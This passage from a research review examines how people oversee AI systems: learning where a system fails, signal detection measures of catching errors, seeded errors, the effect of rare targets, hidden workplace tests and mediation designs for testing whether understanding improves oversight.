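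These habits can make a more capable model do worse on the questions people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a difficult calculus problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and uses it for all three subjects. If there are equal numbers of questions on each subject, a third of the second model's answers are wrong.

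Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models from around 2023. They gave each question a score of

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average by the highest possible value. A larger *α* represents a more cautious user. With *α* = 1, the user relies on the model when they are at least 50% sure of it, and with *α* = 99, only when they are at least 99% sure. Higher scores mean that people's beliefs fit the model better.

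| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for the least cautious users and the worst for the most cautious. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score for the most cautious users. Some of Llama-2's failures surprised people. It solved a problem about consumption and saving but got a basic arithmetic question wrong, and it tracked the positions of soccer players in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording.

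The score in the last column depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, because wrong answers carry so much weight. Dividing by the highest possible value removes the effect of how many it gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident that the model could answer the questions it failed on. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people apparently could anticipate GPT-4's failures no better than a weak model's. This doesn't show that people would encounter more failures with GPT-4, which made fewer errors overall.

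The study also didn't observe anyone choosing questions for a model. The calculation uses BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, and real users see more than one. Still, the results fit what Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia experiment, where people expected an AI system's abilities in different topics to be more closely correlated than a human partner's.

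### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Researchers describe AI systems as having a "jagged frontier" because they fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. Failures on easy tasks might make people trust a system less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents each time they correctly guessed whether it would succeed. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

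Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants had reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the error rates alone, the chance they were bidding on was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. However, participants also had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

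The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). They cite earlier studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss in which people did judge a system to be less accurate after it failed on something easy. In a questionnaire in the new experiment, easy errors also lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy diagrams.

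Anthis and colleagues suggest that when a system is jagged, it matters both whether its pattern of errors matches what people expected and how clearly people can see that pattern. Calculators are nothing like people, but people know what they can do and rely on them without hesitation. Both patterns in this experiment were easy to see. The researchers propose a follow-up with patterns that are harder to notice, which they expect to reduce reliance more than unexpected ones do.

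For oversight, it also matters whether people bid less on the *kind* of diagram the tool had failed on, which an average over all diagrams can't show. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors paper on mental models and team performance, notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors.

### Learning where a translation system fails

Bad translations often contain hints that they are wrong, unlike Marvin's answers. The speech translation study by Han and colleagues shows what people learn from such hints. Its 45 participants listened to French sentences and chose which of the machine translations to have a professional redo. A separate AI system then used the resulting passage to answer a question. A right answer earned 12 points, reduced in proportion to the share of sentences sent to the professional, so replacing one sentence out of four left 9 points. Participants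 lost 6 points if they missed the mistranslation that misled the question-answering system.

Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got closer to the best possible score, while people with only basic French fell further behind it because they tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, a study of 452 people at a museum by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, found, however, that people who didn't know both languages often relied on machine translation too much, because they had few ways to evaluate it and few alternatives. People who can't judge a translation may accept too much or too little, depending on the consequences of a mistake.

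Participants in the French study learned most from translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and from speech that was noisy or contained words that sound alike. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic. The system translated passages about sports worse than passages about science. Participants knew every passage would be about one or the other, but they seem to have made little use of this.

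Anyone who reads English well can recognize an awkward sentence as a sign of a possible error. To learn that the system does badly on passages about sports, a person has to remember how it did on earlier passages and notice what the bad ones had in common. The participants apparently got better at spotting bad sentences but learned less about where the system was weak. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the scoring. Because 11 of the 16 passages contained an error that led to a wrong answer, participants had far more failures to learn from than they would in normal use.

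One group of participants also saw the system's transcript of the speech, and another saw highlighting on probable errors in the translation. With highlighting, 70% of the questions got a right answer, compared with 65% without help, but the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because people often replaced whatever was highlighted. The highlighting helped them catch more errors but didn't help them tell which ones mattered. Most users couldn't expect highlighting this good, because the software that produced it had access to a correct English version. Transcripts raised the average score slightly, to 49.8. They helped people with intermediate French most, and fluent speakers did worse with them, possibly because they listened less carefully, but each combination of language level and type of help had only four to seven people.

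### How confident readers are in an answer

A language model's confidence in an answer partly indicates whether the answer is right, but readers may not be able to infer that confidence from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and the reader's confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to a statement from UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the models' explanations to reflect the models' confidence.

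Even if both gaps closed completely, readers would recognize a model's errors only as well as the model does, and models are far from perfect at this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites Farquhar and colleagues, who tested a measure of confidence on 30 combinations of models and tasks. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2026 paper also describes a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce this to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

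### What changes as failures become rarer

The experiments that let people learn from experience used systems that failed often. The diagram tool failed in 10% to 50% of the demonstrations, and Marvin was wrong about 15% to 20% of the time in the update experiment. A worker whose Marvin is right 80% of the time sees about nine errors in 45 rounds. If Marvin were right 99% of the time, the worker would need about 900 rounds to see that many, and would have to remember the early errors long enough to notice what they had in common with later ones.

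People also have less reason to learn the error boundary when errors are rare. With the payoffs in Marvin's game and an accuracy of 99%, a worker who accepts everything earns 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 16 = 3.80 cents per object. Knowing the boundary perfectly would raise this to only 3.96 cents, so ignoring it is reasonable unless errors are very expensive. Accepting everything would stop being profitable only if a wrong answer cost at least $3.96, almost 25 times as much as in the game. Errors in medical or legal systems may well be that expensive, but the people overseeing those systems get no more practice than anyone else.

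The remaining failures may also be harder to recognize. If translations become fluent even when they are wrong, people can no longer learn from awkward phrasing, which taught participants in the French study the most. And if a system succeeds at nearly every difficult task, people who generalize about it as they would about a person will expect it to succeed at any easier task.

Updates make failures harder to predict, because a user who needs hundreds of cases to learn a system's error boundary may not finish before a new version changes it. Descriptions of the system's behavior based on the developer's tests could spare users some of this learning.

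## How can researchers tell whether someone is overseeing an AI system well?

A person may know where a system tends to fail and still miss a failure when it happens, so researchers need to measure oversight separately. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Researchers can seldom observe harm in experiments, so they usually count the wrong outputs that people catch. They also need to count the right outputs that people reject, as the DocBot example showed.

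Regulators will face the same problem. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests under the EU AI Act will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting.

### Seeded errors

An AI system's natural errors are hard to use in tests because they may be too rare for a short experiment, and the researchers may not know about all of them. Many researchers therefore use seeded errors, which they add to the output themselves, as Rismani and colleagues did with the misspellings in their cover letters. The researchers can then show every participant the same errors, and they know which responses are correct. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that software testers plant faults for a similar purpose and that nuclear plants test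 reactor operators on simulated emergencies.

Good seeded errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in ten scientific papers. The models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. Some of the harder errors were made by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated.

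A seeded error also has to be a real error. *Tampered ML* (2026) had human reviewers compare the original design of a machine learning experiment with a copy containing a planted flaw. The reviewers chose the sounder design before learning what the flaw was, then judged whether the flaw was fair and consequential. Without a step like this, researchers might penalize participants for ignoring something that didn't matter. Researchers also need to check the unaltered outputs for mistakes. Otherwise, a participant who spots one that the researchers missed gets marked down for a false alarm.

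Gan and Gan point out that seeded errors measure detection only of the kinds of error that were seeded. This is a further difficulty for research on mental models, because someone who has learned where a system really fails will look hardest there. If researchers seed errors elsewhere, this knowledge won't help in the experiment and may even draw attention away from the errors. A fair test needs errors of the kinds the system makes, in the kinds of cases where it makes them.

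### Oversight as signal detection

Suppose two groups each check the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Right outputs flagged (of 80) | 24 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 86 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.16 | 0.82 |

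Group A catches more errors than group B, but it also flags 40 outputs, compared with group B's 14. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, since someone who flagged all 100 outputs would get full marks. Counting correct decisions can instead reward accepting everything. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, more than group A. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues that overall performance can hide differences in the errors people make and in how much evidence they require.

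Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, make the case for analyzing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates skill from suspicion. The theory assumes that each output leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. The checker flags every output that exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, measured in standard deviations:

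*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842, 30% becomes −0.524 and 5% becomes −1.64. Group A's sensitivity is 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37, and group B's is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64. A person who flags wrong and right outputs at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0, however many errors they catch.

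Response bias is a person's general readiness to flag or accept outputs, and it depends on where they set the threshold. A common measure is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here a negative value means that the person flags readily, and a positive value means that they are reluctant to flag. The signs can be reversed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the thing to detect, so a negative value there means that the person readily accepts the AI system's recommendations.

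Group A lets through four errors and group B lets through ten, but group A raises 20 more false alarms. Group A is still better if a missed error does more than 20/6, or about 3.3, times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true in cancer screening, where a patient may die because of a missed error but may just need another scan after a false alarm.

But group B could do better still by flagging more readily. Gan and Gan work through a case with group B's rates. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, detection rises from 50% to 79% with no increase in skill. Group B would then catch about 16 errors, as many as group A, but with 16 false alarms instead of group A's 24. Group B may only need an instruction or an incentive to flag more, while group A needs to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A warning about an AI system can raise the number of errors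 people catch by making them suspicious of everything, and researchers who don't record false alarms will mistake this for better understanding.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are as well as on what each mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If correct decisions cost nothing, a checker should flag an output when the evidence is more typical of a wrong output than of a right one by a factor of at least

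(share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When 20% of outputs are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, this factor is 4. Group B's behavior corresponds to a factor of 3.9, which is almost ideal. Group A's corresponds to 0.8, which would be ideal if a miss were five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of outputs were wrong and the two mistakes were still equally bad, the factor would be 49, and a person with group B's sensitivity would make the fewest mistakes by catching 6% of the errors. A low detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to a reliable system, unless misses are much worse than false alarms.

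These measures need a lot of data. A participant who catches all five errors in a short test has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the errors, which turns five out of five into 5.5/6, or 92%. Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If each column of the table came from a single person, the difference of 0.28 in sensitivity would have a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, the sensitivity of someone with group B's rates has a standard error of about 0.25. Adding 300 more right outputs reduces this to 0.16, because false alarms are so rare at group B's threshold that most of the uncertainty comes from them.

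### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe what people decide, but not how they got there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed the process step by step with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills and an AI agent that wrote code for them. They distinguish between three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how well people think they checked the work. Participants rated their confidence in the final code and the thoroughness of their checking, both from 1 to 5.
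- **Behavioral oversight** is what people visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the seeded defect.

Each participant did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before handing it in. Programs with silent defects passed these checks, while the visibly failing ones did not and had a comment pointing out the problem. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They saw their results after the first round.

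In one task, the agent had to calculate what members owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund could reveal this, because the total should have been zero, but a test with a cancelled charge could not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The researchers traced how far each case got:

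| Stage reached | All cases | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | 36 | 35 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's risks | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

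Most participants did some extra checking, but it was often too general to help. In 23 cases they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In five cases participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realize what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Two more repairs happened without a targeted check.

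The main difficulty was therefore knowing what to test. Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Regular users presumably have a good functional model of such agents, so this is weak evidence that a functional model is not enough, though the scripted defects may not resemble the mistakes these users had seen real agents make.

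Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were clearly more likely to recognize the defect. By the second round they had practiced and seen their results, so they may have become more skilled, more suspicious, or both. Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so readers cannot calculate sensitivity and separate these explanations.

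Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed than on those they missed (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements, heart activity and breathing did not reliably indicate whether someone would succeed.

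A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 noticed that a scheduling program wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends at least as much on which defects were chosen as on the participants' ability.

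### How the frequency of errors affects detection

Two thirds of the programs in this experiment started out faulty. Other experiments also include far more errors than people would see at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In real breast screening, only three or four of every 1,000 women have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

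People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, under invented names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. The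 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

Part of this difference probably comes from a higher threshold in the clinic, meaning that people there needed more evidence before raising the alarm. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which is consistent with a higher threshold, though this difference was not statistically significant. The rates also imply a lower sensitivity in the clinic (about 1.37 against 1.79), so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. With only 100 readings in the clinic, the gap in sensitivity could be due to chance. The settings also differed in other ways, since the laboratory radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them.

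Adding more checkers does not always reduce the number of missed targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors. But in one experiment where 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgments made the miss rate worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, which was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it mainly lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

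The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. These experiments also involved searching images, not checking AI-written text or code. But anyone who checks a reliable system has the same reason to raise their threshold for flagging an error, so a hit rate measured when 20% of outputs are wrong probably overstates the share of errors the same people would catch if only 1% were wrong.

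### Long watches and the cost of checking

Laboratory sessions are short compared with an overseer's job. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), earlier research shows that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. This fits Bainbridge's warning about monitoring. How far it applies depends on the work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Reviewing a finished draft is more like reading a medical image, while watching an AI agent act in real time is more like waiting for a brief signal.

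Records from real work cover longer periods but seldom show which outputs were wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience. The study had no measure of the code's quality, so it could not show whether the reviewers had become careless or the code had improved.

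Experiments also tend to give participants little reason to limit their checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent five minutes longer on silent defects they fixed than on those they missed. If every third program has a silent defect, spending an extra five minutes on each program takes 15 minutes per defect. If only one program in 100 has one, it takes more than eight hours per defect, even if the checker never misses any. Both figures are too high if some of the extra time went into repairs. A participant with nothing else to do may check everything, while the same person at work would reasonably check very little. Researchers can build this tradeoff into an experiment by recording how long people take or by charging them for each check.

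### When people know they are being tested

Participants in an experiment often suspect that it contains mistakes for them to find. One participant in the programming study, after failing a task in the first round, thought there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. Knowing they are being tested can also make participants put in less effort. Another participant felt the tasks were low stakes and not worth much checking. Researchers therefore can't assume that laboratory results always overstate how well people oversee AI systems.

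Hiding test cases in normal work avoids much of this problem. The radiologists in the hospital study had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which mammograms were tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that organizations plant known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The organization would need a reliable way to remove any planted errors the overseer misses. The hospital study handled this by blocking its test cases from official interpretation.

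Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. Overseers who know that their employer counts the planted errors they miss may learn what those errors look like and search for them.

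Hidden tests are also slow if researchers plant errors rarely enough to leave the frequency of errors nearly unchanged. With one planted error in every 100 outputs, an overseer would have to check 10,000 outputs to see the 100 errors in Gan and Gan's example.

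## Which experiments can show that understanding improves oversight?

To show that understanding improves oversight, an experiment has to change what people understand about a system and then measure how well they catch its errors. Holstein and Satzger (2025) observe in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that research on helping people work with AI usually measures their decisions without examining how their mental models develop.

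### The basic design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a short lesson about an AI system that summarizes court rulings helps lawyers catch its mistakes. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run the system on many rulings to find out where it fails. Suppose it often leaves out exceptions when a ruling is long.
2. Assign lawyers at random to watch either the lesson or a video that doesn't explain the system.
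3. Give everyone a prediction test. For each of a set of new rulings, the lawyers state the probability that the summary will be right, without seeing it.
4. Have everyone review summaries of other new rulings, some of which contain seeded errors of the kind the system makes. Record how many wrong summaries and how many right ones they reject.
5. Compare the two groups on both the prediction test and the review.

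Because the lesson is assigned at random, the groups should differ only by chance in legal knowledge, patience and other traits. The lawyers review new rulings so that they can't do well just by remembering examples from the lesson.

If the lesson doesn't improve people's scores on the prediction test, the experiment can't show whether knowing where the system fails would help people catch errors. If people catch more errors without predicting better, the lesson probably worked in some other way, such as by making them more careful. If they predict better but catch no more errors, either the knowledge didn't help or the lesson also did harm that canceled the benefit.

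### Why a prediction test is not enough

Prediction tests are quicker to run than realistic review tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether researchers can safely rely on prediction tests alone. They simulated an AI system that judged from photos of food whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, one for each half of the 24 photos. One showed four photos of plates the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. Either could reveal a mistake. For example, the similar plates might show sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce when the real dish was churros with chocolate.

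In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer for each plate after seeing the explanation and the true fat content. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system's answer** | | |
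| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People caught more of the system's mistakes with similar photos than with ingredient lists, but the prediction scores did not indicate this. Ratings from the people who made decisions were misleading, since 63% of them preferred the system with ingredient lists. General suspicion does not fully explain the advantage of the photos, because people rejected right answers about equally often with photos (22%) and with lists (19%). Sensitivity was roughly 1.1 with photos and 0.8 with lists.

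Explanations did help overall. People made the right decision 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% without help.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference between the experiments. People have to study the explanation to predict a system's answer, but they can make a decision without reading the explanation. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photos, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, in which case thinking aloud changes the behavior that researchers want to observe.

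Each participant saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point gap is less than half an error per person. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A more important limitation is that people in the prediction experiment saw an explanation for every plate. Their scores therefore measure how well they could interpret explanations, not what they had learned about the system's error boundary. A test that hides the explanation and the output might predict oversight better.

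### Other ways to study the question

A correlational study measures people's existing mental models and checks whether people with better ones catch more errors. Holstein and Satzger cite research in which experts had more sophisticated mental models than novices and made better decisions. But experts also know more about the task. An experienced lawyer's knowledge of the law may help them both predict where the system will fail and spot a wrong summary. Catching more errors may also improve people's mental models by giving them more chances to learn where the system fails.

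A before-and-after study tests the same people twice, with an explanation in between. This removes stable differences between people but adds the effect of practice. For example, the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed many more silent defects in the second round without any lesson on the AI agent. If they had watched a video between rounds, researchers might have credited the video with the improvement. A control group that does both rounds without the explanation solves this problem.

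Researchers can also change the AI system and leave the explanation alone, as Bansal and colleagues did when they gave Marvin simpler or more complicated error boundaries. Their experiment shows that people do better when a boundary is easier to learn. Holstein and Satzger cite it as showing that accurate mental models improve performance, but it can't show how much a better mental model would help people who use the same system. A simpler boundary is also easier to apply under time pressure, and when errors are partly random, even someone who knows the boundary can't avoid them all.

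All these studies are short. Holstein and Satzger call for long-term research, since nobody has tested how their proposed ways of improving mental models work over time. A study lasting months could show whether a lesson's effect fades, or whether people without the lesson catch up through experience. But it would be harder to control. Lawyers in the same office would tell each other what they had learned, so researchers might have to randomize whole offices. An update to the system could also make the lesson wrong.

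### Separating the effects of an explanation

An explanation can affect someone's oversight by improving their mental model and in other ways at the same time. Mediation analysis tries to separate the indirect effect, which passes through the mental model, from the direct effect, which is everything else.

Suppose the lesson raises lawyers' prediction scores by 20 points. Within each group, each extra point on the prediction test goes with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the share of errors caught. If better predictions cause this rise, the indirect effect is 20 × 0.3 = +6 points. But suppose the lawyers who had the lesson catch 46% of the errors and the others catch 50%. The total effect is −4 points, so

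direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = −4 − 6 = −10

Something else about the lesson lowers detection by 10 points. Perhaps it makes lawyers overconfident, so they read the summaries less closely. If so, a lesson that taught the same facts without raising their confidence might increase detection from 50% to 56%.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, give a precise definition of these effects. Let *M*(1) be the mental model a person would have with the lesson and *M*(0) the one they would have without it. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the share of errors they would catch with mental model *m*, where *t* is 1 if they had the lesson and 0 if they did not. Then

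indirect effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0)) = 46 − 40 = +6

direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 40 − 50 = −10

The researchers observed the 46% and the 50%, but nobody can observe the 40%, because it describes lawyers who had the lesson but kept the mental model they would have had without it. The 40% depends entirely on the assumption that each extra point on the prediction test raises errors caught by 0.3 points.

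That assumption is doubtful because chance decided who got the lesson but not who learned from it. Careful readers probably do better on the prediction test and also catch more errors, even if knowledge of the system contributes nothing. The same data would then fit very different explanations:

| True effect of one point on the prediction test | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +6 | −10 |
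| +0.1 | +2 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.2 | −4 | 0 |

In the last row, all the harm comes from knowledge of the system, perhaps because lawyers check only the long rulings. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no measures, an experiment that randomizes only the explanation can never show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

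Researchers can measure carefulness before the lesson and adjust for it, but they can't be sure they have measured everything that matters. Measurements taken before the lesson also can't account for changes the lesson causes. If the lesson makes lawyers more interested in the system, for example, they may pay more attention in both the prediction test and the review.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) recommends a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, if carefulness accounts for the whole 0.3, the data no longer support the conclusion that understanding helps. The conclusion that something else about the lesson does harm is harder to overturn, because it holds unless the true effect of understanding is −0.2 or lower.

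A company that only wants to know whether to offer this lesson can decide from the total effect, without mediation analysis. The analysis matters when researchers want to know why a lesson failed and what to change.

### Changing the mental model directly

Imai and colleagues point out that researchers who try to avoid the problem with two experiments can get the wrong answer when people differ, even if one experiment shows that the lesson improves mental models and the other shows that better mental models improve oversight.

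Suppose half the lawyers are new to the system. The lesson raises their prediction scores by 40 points, but each point gained lowers their error-detection scores by 0.1 points because they become overconfident. The lesson doesn't change the other lawyers' prediction scores, although each point gained some other way would raise their error-detection scores by 0.7 points. On average, the lesson adds 20 prediction points and each point adds 0.3 error-detection points. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of +6 points, but the true effect is −4 for the new users and zero for the others, or −2 on average.

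A better option is a parallel design, in which researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. In the first, they randomize only the lesson and measure its total effect. In the second, they also randomize the mental model, perhaps by training people to different levels on the prediction test. Comparing people in the second experiment who have the same mental model, with and without the lesson, gives the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

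This requires two assumptions. The first is that people with a given mental model behave the same way however they acquired it. Training that shows lawyers dozens of failures could violate this assumption by also making them suspicious of everything. The second is that the direct effect is the same whatever a person's mental model is. Researchers can check whether this holds on average but not for each individual.

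Nobody can set a person's beliefs exactly, so Imai and colleagues also propose a version that uses encouragement. Researchers could give randomly chosen lawyers extra examples to study and offer them a bonus for doing well on the prediction test. The results would then apply only to people whose mental models respond to the encouragement. Another of their designs puts each person through both conditions in turn, but it works poorly for lessons because people can't unlearn them.

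*Testing Mechanisms* (2024) instead tests whether a mediator could explain the whole effect, without first estimating how the mediator affects the outcome. If the lesson worked only by changing mental models, lawyers whose mental models it didn't change would catch the same errors with or without it. Evidence against this prediction would show that something else about the lesson matters, but wouldn't identify what.

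### What can make the comparison unfair

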